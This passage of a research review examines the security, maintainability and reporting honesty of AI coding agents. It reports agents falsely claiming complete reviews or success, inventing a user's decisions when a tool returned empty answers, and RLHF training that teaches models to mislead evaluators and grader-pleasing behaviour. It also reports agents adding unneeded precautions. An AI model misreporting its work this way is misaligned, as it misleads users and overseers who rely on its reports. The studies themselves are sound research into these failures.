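| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

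Correctness improved before security did. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code for far more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4, but the share of working code that was secure barely changed. Later models improved on security as well. OpenAI's models show a similar recent gain in its agent Codex. Compagna (2026) found in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on 67.6% of tasks and secure on 20.1%, while GPT-6 Astra was correct on 82.1% and secure on 34.1%. The secure share of working code thus rose from 29.7% to 41.5%, as Haynes (2026) calculates in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

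The fourth column matters most for someone who judges software by whether it works. A person who accepted all working code would have accepted an insecure solution in 39% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and in 50% with Claude Fable 5.1, although the newer model is better in both respects. The older model's code more often failed to work, which gave the user a reason to reject it.

One task that only Fable 5.1 solved securely resembles the Lovable case. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, makes its error log available at a web address. The original code served the log as a plain file, which bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Before writing anything, Fable 5.1 read the code that handles logins and serves files, and noted that plain files skip the check. It then put the log behind a login.

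The improvement is harder to measure precisely because the original fixes are public, and a model may remember them from training or find them online. Endor Labs has a language model examine suspicious runs and removes confirmed cases of this from the scores. Without this correction, Claude Opus 5 would beat Fable 5.1 on security, 46.4% to 41.3%. The secure share of working code would be 41% for Fable 5.0 and 44% for Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5.0 depends on the correction.

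The scoring has also changed over time. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* gives GPT-5.4 with Codex a secure rate of 17.3%, but the later table gives 21.8% for a test with the same date. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a rise from 6% to 37% is too large to dismiss as a result of scoring changes.

Other tests suggest slower progress. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by Ilya Kabanov of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks. The models wrote correct code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the four models' answers were both correct and free of the flaw being tested. Checkmarx, which also sells security tools, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. *AI-generated code security has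 stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode followed more than 100 models for a year and found that their average security pass rate stayed at 56%. An average over so many models can hide gains by the best ones.

Deng and colleagues also had three versions of GPT-5.6 redo 70 of the tasks that had produced vulnerabilities in their sample. Given a short request in non-expert language, the weakest version reintroduced the vulnerability in 39.5% of runs, the middle one in 25.7% and the strongest in 26.2%. Most runs did not reintroduce the vulnerability, but the strongest model was no safer than the middle one.

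Working code can be insecure partly because agents often stop once the functional tests pass. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks that both had solved correctly. Qwen, the less secure of the two, was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant risk. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, passing the security tests correlated more strongly with adding a protection against that risk (0.47) than with testing for it (0.20).

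### The rate depends on the tasks

Even for recent models, results vary widely between benchmarks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests six leading agents on 450 tasks in seven languages, from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The best agent wrote code that was both correct and secure on only 25% of tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 did so in 86.7% of attempts on a different set of 48 tasks. Its code worked in 94.2% of attempts, so about 92% of the working code was also secure.

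Results on BaxBench, where models write the server side of a web application from scratch, fall between these extremes. According to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure code on 56% of the tasks in the published results and 61% in a repeat, both without a security reminder. The same model scored 8.4% on Endor Labs' tasks with Claude Code. The agent set-up and scoring also differed, but the gap is so large that a model's security rate is meaningless unless the tasks are named.

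For the tennis club, the 200 audited applications are a better guide than any of these benchmarks because, like the club's booking page, they are complete web applications, written almost entirely by AI, that their owners put online. The booking page may be simpler than most of them, and a newer model may have written it. But even the smallest audited applications, those with up to 5,000 lines, averaged two vulnerabilities.

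## Is agent-written code harder to maintain?

Duplicated code, such as the opening hours repeated in five files of the tennis club's booking page, causes no problems until someone has to change it. If a programmer then misses one copy, the calendar may show an evening hour as available when the booking form rejects it.

Needless complexity also causes problems later, because a programmer who wants to change one rule must first understand special cases that the program never needed. Unclear structure makes it hard to tell which part of the program does what, so a change in one place can break something elsewhere. Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt. Under the definition used in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), they are "expedient in the short term" but make later changes more expensive or even impossible.

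Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-CI* that a brittle quick fix and a clean, extensible one can pass the same tests, and that the difference appears only when the code has to change. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) cite the software engineer Barry Boehm's estimate that maintenance makes up around 70% of a program's total cost.

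### Five ways to measure maintainability

| Measure | What researchers count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a scanner finds without running the code | Some are false alarms, and larger programs have more of them |
| Complexity | Branches, loops and the nesting of one inside another | A high score is a sign of difficulty, not a measured cost |
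| Later rewriting | How soon someone changes or deletes a line | Good code also changes when needs change |
| Reverts | Changes that a team undoes completely | Teams mostly revert faults they notice early |
| The next developer's time | How long a newcomer takes to extend the code | Experiments are expensive and therefore small |

The time the next developer spends on the code is the closest measure of maintainability, and the other four measures are substitutes that researchers can collect from thousands of projects. Results differ between studies. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks.

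### Projects that adopted Cursor

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by a configuration file that tells Cursor's AI how to behave, and used the date the file first appeared as the adoption date.

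Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others. The researchers therefore matched the Cursor projects with 1,380 projects that had no such file but had the same main programming language and a similar age and level of recent activity. They then compared changes over time in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if warnings rose by 50% in the Cursor projects and by 15% in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 1.50 / 1.15 ≈ 1.30, an increase of 30%.

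Projects that adopted Cursor made 55.4% more commits in the first month than they otherwise would have and 14.5% more in the second, but the gain then disappeared. After adoption, there were 30.3% more static-analysis warnings on average, and the total complexity of the code was 41.6% higher. Both increases lasted. The 7.0% rise in the share of duplicated lines was not statistically significant.

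Much of this increase came from the projects having more code. In a second model, which accounts for changes in each project's size from month to month, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and complexity was only 9% higher than in comparable projects. The 9% is the better estimate of how much worse the code itself became, but a project's owner still has to deal with the whole increase because the additional code also needs maintenance.

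The researchers also estimated that doubling a project's complexity reduces the number of lines its developers add the next month by 64.5%. However, if their coefficient of −0.718 relates the logarithms of the two quantities, doubling complexity would multiply the lines added by 2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61, a reduction of 39%. By the same formula, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%. That is far too little to cancel the initial gain from Cursor, and He and colleagues suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using it.

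A configuration file shows only that someone tried Cursor, not how much they used it. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the file also wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increases. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study does not compare AI with no AI. It also covers a period when Cursor's agent was new. The company released it in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025.

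### Handing the code to another developer

Borg and colleagues directly measured how long developers took to extend other people's code. In late 2024 and early 2025, they had programmers add a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. The programmers produced 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. Another 75 developers then each received one of these solutions at random and extended it by hand, without knowing who had written it.

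The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The data are therefore compatible with AI-assisted code taking about a fifth longer to extend. With 75 people, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. The times were also imprecise, because nearly half of all participants had interrupted their work and the researchers often had to rely on participants' estimates.

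Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls with each sign of awkward structure. (Borg works for CodeScene, which makes the metric.) The score is an average across files, weighted by their size, so it can't show whether there is too much code. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, compared with a median of 123 among AI users, and got the second-highest score in the first phase. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large page-design library. Each file may have been tidy, but the next developer had far more to look through.

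The experiment is good evidence that AI assistants don't make code much harder to maintain when professionals use them on a small task. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, because most of the AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and the researchers saw no one hand the entire task to an autonomous agent.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with the same lead researcher as the Cursor study, examined 802 developers at a software company. The company's chief technology officer had asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

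The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly over this period, and it did not rise for individual developers when they began using AI. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

The number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests stays constant or falls. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers made an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that started with one revert in every 100 pull requests would now have 1.4 in 180, so the share would have dropped from 1% to 0.78% while the team undid 40% more changes. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than output as a whole, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

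Reverts also miss slow decay, because teams revert a change when it breaks something and undoing it is the quickest remedy. No team would revert the tennis club's page for having five copies of the opening hours, since the page works. By the time the copies cause trouble, other features depend on those files, so a programmer would correct the copies instead of removing the original change.

Human reviewers at this company were looking at less of the code, so they had fewer chances to object to the copies early. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. He and colleagues accept that reverts and follow-up fixes do not measure maintainability, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

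### How measurement choices can reverse a verdict

Later rewriting should reveal slower problems, because bad code presumably needs replacing sooner. Earlier studies disagreed about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or less long. Rahman and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the counting. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. (The SWE-chat figures on how much agent code developers keep stop at the commit, whereas this study begins when the code joins the project.)

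Their main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely an agent's line and a human's line are to be modified at any given moment if nobody has modified them yet. A value below 1 means agents' lines last longer. The researchers separate Devin, which works largely on its own, from agents that a developer supervises more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. The ratios in the table compare code within the same projects.

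| Way of counting | Modified lines, agents / humans | All agents | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line | 23.3% / 50.3% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Without copied or generated files | 23.4% / 30.1% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| The same, but each pull request counts once | 28.0% / 34.5% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The top row probably overstates how often human code needs changing. It shows a rate more than twice the agents', but 34.1% of the human lines were in files that people had copied from other projects or that tools had generated, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. When a tool regenerates such a file, it replaces all the lines at once, so these changes don't measure how well a person wrote the code. Without these files, the human figure falls from 50.3% to 30.1%.

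A few very large pull requests still dominate the result. The largest one written by a human added more than 34,000 lines, as many as hundreds of ordinary changes combined. When every pull request counts equally, the advantage of agents' code becomes statistically significant. That advantage comes entirely from the supervised agents, while Devin's code does not differ detectably from human code.

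Devin's result can also become unfavourable if the analysis counts blocks of neighbouring lines instead of single lines. When every block counts equally, the ratio is 1.24 (p = 0.049), so a researcher who ran only this analysis could have reported that Devin's code needs changing sooner. When each pull request counts once, the ratio for blocks is 1.11 and no longer significant.

The last choice is how to estimate statistical uncertainty. If one commit rewrites a file with 1,000 of Devin's lines, a method that treats lines as independent counts this as 1,000 pieces of evidence, although one programmer made one decision. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across projects. When they treated lines as independent, 15 of the 22 found that Devin's code was modified sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three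 did, no more than chance would produce. None of the analyses that compared code within projects found a difference.

Even the reasons an analysis finds for changes depend on its method. An earlier version of the analysis identified changes that prevent future problems with a keyword search that included "auth", meant to find work on logins. That keyword also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of preventive changes to 29.7% for agents' code, compared with 18.8% for human code.

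The result was more stable for supervised agents. Almost none of the analyses found that their code was modified sooner. But code can go unmodified because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it. Rahman and colleagues treat a modification as neutral because people also change code to add features. How long code goes unmodified is therefore weak evidence about how easy it is to maintain.

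### What happens over repeated changes

Benchmarks can test maintainability more directly by making agents live with their own earlier work. The SWE-CI benchmark has 100 tasks from real projects, each covering an average of 233 days of development. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The main score is a weighted average of progress after each round:

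score = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the share of the originally missing tests that pass after round i, or a negative number if fewer tests pass than at the start. When γ is above 1, later rounds count more, so early shortcuts that hinder later work lower the score. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company.

Most of the 20 models still caused at least one regression, where a change makes a previously passing test fail, in more than 75% of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions in more than half. However, these rates probably overstate the problem, because the instructions prohibited both agents from running tests themselves, which coding agents normally do.

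Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with human solutions on tasks the models had solved. It followed surface conventions, such as line length and naming, better than the human code for 15 of the 20 models, but scored worse for all 20 on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. METR's maintainers had likewise rejected some passing changes only for poor code quality. The agents' changes were also shorter than the human ones, which the researchers interpret as a failure to invest in structure. But the agents had been told to make only necessary changes, so they may have written less partly because they were following that instruction.

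An agent's success rate may fall over many rounds because its earlier code was bad or because later tasks are harder. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations. They built 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

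The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code was already failing some of those earlier tests when the new task began. Agents almost never repaired these failures, partly because nobody asked them to, and only 1.9% of these cases ended with every test passing.

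When the agent's earlier code did pass all the tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents succeeded in 56.6% of cases when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. After excluding tasks that the earlier work had already solved or that could not be checked, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agent's code. The interval ran from −0.5 to 6.1, so a disadvantage of more than half a point is unlikely.

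These results suggest that the main problem for the next agent is broken behaviour, not awkward structure. Broken behaviour here includes missing features. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next attempt started without that feature. Structure can still matter in individual cases. In one project that needed to run on a newer version of Python, the developer defined a replacement for an outdated command once for the whole file. The agent corrected only the places that the task used, and later failed a task that it could solve when it started from the developer's version.

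The study covers only three changes per sequence, mostly in small projects (median 1,744 lines). An agent can also read confusing code quickly and without irritation, so its success may not reliably predict how well a human programmer would do.

### Precautions nobody needed

Agents can also add protections to a project against problems that cannot occur. *ParanoiaEval* measures this with 200 pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact. For example, one task might state that a program can regenerate a certain file, which makes a backup pointless. In the other task, that fact is missing or reversed, so the same backup could be sensible.

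Eight models working in Claude Code or Codex took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and tool, even though the fact that made the precautions unnecessary was available. Models that completed more tasks were not better at avoiding these precautions. Some, such as repeated testing, only waste time. Others, such as extra checks and fallback routines, stay in the code, where a later programmer has to work out what they guard against.

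Twenty developers rated their satisfaction with runs that included unnecessary precautions 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale. This is one of the few cases where impressions appear to follow something related to maintainability, though the lower ratings may partly reflect time wasted during the run. The tennis club's secretary, who isn't a developer, would probably not notice an unnecessary check in the code and might be reassured by an agent that mentions its many safeguards.

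### Which results apply to current agents

The 41.6% rise in complexity was measured with tools from 2024 and 2025, so it is not a sound estimate for agents of late 2026. Much of the rise occurred because AI helps people produce more code, and this factor has become more important since then. The experiment by Borg and colleagues is equally dated, so it cannot show that current agents are harmless.

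The comparison by Pan and colleagues is the best evidence on current agents, although stronger models than the two they tested are now available. A model that makes fewer mistakes should cause fewer failures when its code is next changed, so the 5.6-point gap may already be smaller for the best agents. It is less certain that their code is also easier to understand. Pan and colleagues looked for properties of the earlier code that made the next task more likely to fail, including its complexity and the number of extra lines, and found none. But they had only 36 such failures to analyse, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

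If another agent makes the next change to the tennis club's application, preserving what already works probably matters more than keeping the files tidy. If the club hires a programmer instead, there is little evidence about how hard the code would be to maintain, because none of these experiments gave a human developer an application that an agent had written for someone who never read the code.

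## Why does flawed work look finished?

The tennis club's booking page looked finished because it opened, took a booking and came with a report that everything worked. Work can show all of these signs and still have serious flaws. Some explanations for this have much better evidence than others. In controlled experiments, programmers approved about half of the faulty checks they saw, and students understood less of their own code when an agent had written it. Other researchers have counted false claims in agents' reports. For current agents, the idea that training rewards the appearance of success is still mostly an inference. None of this research measures how much each cause adds to the false approval rate.

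### A demonstration follows the expected path

A few successful tries can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault spoils one booking in 50, at random. The chance that five test bookings all succeed is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, but the chance that at least one of the next 100 bookings fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the fault depends on something the secretary never does, such as booking under a name with an apostrophe, no number of test bookings will reveal it.

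*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from the SWE-chat sessions in which an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. Anyone whose search had fewer than 100 results would have seen a complete list and not noticed the problem.

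An agent's own tests can be just as narrow. In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it would start, using a stand-in for the program it had to work with. The plugin passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it with the real program. Ordinary use was enough to reveal the fault because it involved something the agent's test had left out.

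### The agent writes its own closing report

When an agent stops, it usually summarises what it has done, and a user who hasn't followed the work may have no other account of it. Yang and colleagues call a claim in such a report unfaithful if the session's records contradict it or don't fully support it. They checked 435 reports, each from a different SWE-chat session, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37% (95% confidence interval about 33% to 42%). Of those 162 reports, 57 contained three or more.

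Some of these claims matter little, such as one agent's report of 14 items on a to-do list that had ten. The researchers analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. The share may be lower among false claims in general, because users can challenge "it works now" after trying the program more easily than they can challenge a wrong explanation of how the code works.

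Much of the work behind these claims was real. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to a different copy of the project from the one the user wanted.

Severe cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post from the research organisation Transluce, reports severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, counting a case as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one example, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time and saved the results as the user's own decisions. The user later asked where the answers had come from. A language model judged the sessions and a second one tried to refute every severe verdict. This helps avoid false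 alarms, but the researchers probably missed some severe cases as a result.

These figures cover all sessions, including those in which the agent finished the job. The rates are far higher for unfinished work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, in 1,140 completed runs. Agents were asked to review sets of files with a few planted defects, such as the code of a billing service, and to state how much they had covered. The log of each run showed which files the agent had opened, and a file counted as opened even if the agent saw only one line of it.

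| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents skipped files in 774 runs and misled the user in 622 of those (80.4%). The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and stronger models from the same company were no more candid. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew to look further, whereas users who were falsely told that the review was complete had no warning.

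Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 80.4% is not a rate for everyday work. But the tasks were feasible, the files fitted into every model's working memory, and nobody pressured the agents to claim success.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success when they have failed, using two benchmarks in which a program can check whether the agent achieved the goal. In most of the customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. In the telecom tasks, where the customer can also act on the system, they did so in only 3%. False claims may be harder to sustain when the customer can see that the phone still has no signal, though the telecom tasks may differ in other ways too. Coding agents that ended by explicitly stating whether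 they had succeeded claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

Agents' reports also err mostly by overstating success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. Nine of their final reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports where agents admitted partial completion or failure. A delegator can therefore rely on an agent's admission of failure much more than on its claim of success, just as a rejection was more informative than an approval in the worked example.

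Newer models seem to do better on some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model less often falsely claims to have completed tasks than previous models did. According to a marketing agency's summary of an earlier system card (Digital Applied, 2026), Claude Fable 5 summarized its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the file reviews, Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 39 of the 53 runs in which it had skipped files, so a large gain on one test of honesty evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

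Reports can also mislead by omission. OpenAI said in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks and had not disclosed it.

These studies measure how often users receive false information, not how often it changes their decisions. To measure that, researchers would have to give people the same flawed work with different closing reports. Yang and colleagues could follow only the cases that users noticed. Sorting those out took a median of three further messages and less than six minutes of recorded agent time, a small burden compared with the harm from a false claim that nobody questions.

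### How programmers judged plausible assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people can tell if plausible output from an AI model is correct. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that must hold at that point, and the program stops with an error if it doesn't. Some researchers have proposed that programmers review short assertions instead of reading all the code a model writes, which only works if people can judge the assertions.

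One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns their common values, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. A faulty assertion for this function computes the expected result by keeping every value in the first list that also occurs in the second. It doesn't remove repeats, so the expected result is [1, 1] and the assertion raises an error even though the function is right. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version recognised it as right. This was the largest gap for any function, though on average only about 14 people judged each assertion.

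86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged up to ten assertions each. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. More experienced participants did no better.

The participants had some ability to tell the assertions apart, since they approved 74% of the correct ones and only 51% of the incorrect ones, so the 49% doesn't mean they were just guessing. But that ability doesn't help much in practice. If half of all assertions are wrong, about 41% of those that such programmers approve will still be wrong (51 / (51 + 74)).

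Participants also took longer to find a fault than to miss one, averaging 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. In a separate study, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that would break it, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. Someone who tries a finished program and suspects nothing may likewise never look for the input that breaks it.

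Most assertions in the main experiment came with a comment explaining them in ordinary language. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but even comments that described the assertion exactly did not improve accuracy. Incomplete comments caused the most trouble. One described the returned values as sorted and present in both lists, but left out the condition that none may repeat.

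Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy with incomplete comments was significantly lower only than with exact comments (p = 0.037), and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. However, participants were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a poor explanation raises confidence than that it lowers accuracy.

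All 26 functions were short, and the assertions and comments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models should write fewer wrong assertions and better comments. The participants' difficulty in spotting a plausible error may have changed less, since it concerns people rather than models. No participant judged a whole application or an agent's closing report, so it is plausible but unproven that a fluent summary affects the secretary in the same way.

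An older experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), found a similar mismatch in code security. Participants given an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model of that time wrote less secure code than those without it, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The result is weak evidence about the security of code from current models, but it is an early sign that AI help can raise confidence while quality falls.

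### Less writing and less understanding

A user who understood the code would have some protection against being misled by a successful demonstration and a confident report. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested how working with an agent affects that understanding. In the study, 54 computer science students programmed a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. A random half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general code examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

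The students with the agent finished faster, and their games met more of the requirements. The researchers then hid the code and asked each student about it.

| Question about the student's own code | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names does it contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of two equivalent passages is yours? | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 |
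| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

The second row partly tests memory, since people recognise what they typed themselves. The third is better evidence of poor understanding. The last row is a reason for caution, because the agent's users were just as good at predicting what a change would do, which is close to what a reviewer needs.

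Next, all the students had to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent started from better code but did not do significantly better. According to the researchers' statistical model, the better code raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, and their weaker understanding lowered their scores by about 20. These two estimates are less certain than the main results because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the levels of understanding.

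The agent displayed every change for review, but students accepted all the changes with one click in about half of the cases and went through them file by file in only 14%. Students who sometimes reviewed file by file understood their code better, but they already knew more about web programming. Two students said they felt no need to review the changes because they could preview the page.

The students were aware of this. Their ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their test scores, and the agent's users reported understanding less. The students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Even those who had used the chatbot rated their wish to use an agent for new tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 4.1 for the option of switching between the two.

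The experiment shows that an agent can reduce people's understanding of their code, at least for students building a small game with a 2025 model. It doesn't show that they then accept more defects, because the researchers didn't ask anyone to find faults, and the students who used the agent handed in better games. Field data are consistent with people also checking less as agents do more. The vibe coders in SWE-chat deleted less of the agent's code than other users did, and at the company that doubled its output with AI, humans reviewed a smaller share of the changes.

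### When training rewards approval

Developers train models partly on grades given to the models' work. A model produces an answer, a person or another model grades it, and training makes answers like those with high grades more likely. The grade reflects what the evaluator noticed, so if the evaluator misses a flaw and approves the answer, training reinforces that answer as if it were good.

Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point for approved work, none for rejected work and 0.3 for an honest report that the work is incomplete. If the evaluator accepts 80% of defective work, as the delegator did in the worked example, claiming that defective work is a success earns 0.8 points on average. An honest report would earn more only if the evaluator accepted less than 30% of defective work. The model can learn to make false claims without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior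 earned points.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for such training when people provide the judgements.) Their evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer. After training, the models convinced evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions on a long text and about 18 for programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of, and the code had become harder to read. The models were small even for 2024, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how strong it is in the agents of late 2026.

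More recent evidence is less direct. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48% of the runs in which they had skipped files. Either the new training did not carry over to long reviews, or such claims also have another cause.

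AI judges, like people, can be swayed by confident claims of success. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what software tools would return. During training, it began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Advani tested five AI judges on finished customer-service tasks and found that they relied on confident closing language. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false success from real success. A developer who used such judges in training could unintentionally reward confident endings.

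Persuasive words are not enough by themselves, however. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a GPT-4-based judge preferred fixed, persuasive replies that said nothing about the task in less than 1% of comparisons. If training does reward persuasion, it probably does so mainly when the work is good enough to be believable.

Anthropic's records show that current models take the grader into account. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 referred to a grader in most of the longer coding tasks, even though the instructions had not mentioned one. The rate stayed roughly constant afterwards, so this stage of training did not obviously strengthen the habit. A model can also think about a grader without trying to mislead it.

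Smyth and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn to claim unfinished work is done without ever being rewarded for a false claim. If its training tasks were easy enough to finish every time, every report of finished work would have been true. The model could then have learned to report that it had finished whether or not it had, and this would show only later, on a task so long or tedious that it stopped early. The researchers did not test either explanation. A future study could distinguish between them by training two copies of a model on the same difficult tasks, letting the grader see the full record of actions for only one copy, and comparing how often each later claims work it has not done.

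## What do non-experts miss?

Suppose a tennis club's treasurer asks a coding agent for a page that invoices members for court hire. The first invoice adds up correctly but lacks the legally required tax number. The treasurer would probably notice this at once, because it takes knowledge of invoices rather than software. But the treasurer would probably not discover that anyone can open another member's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. A programmer might find that flaw within minutes but overlook the missing tax number.

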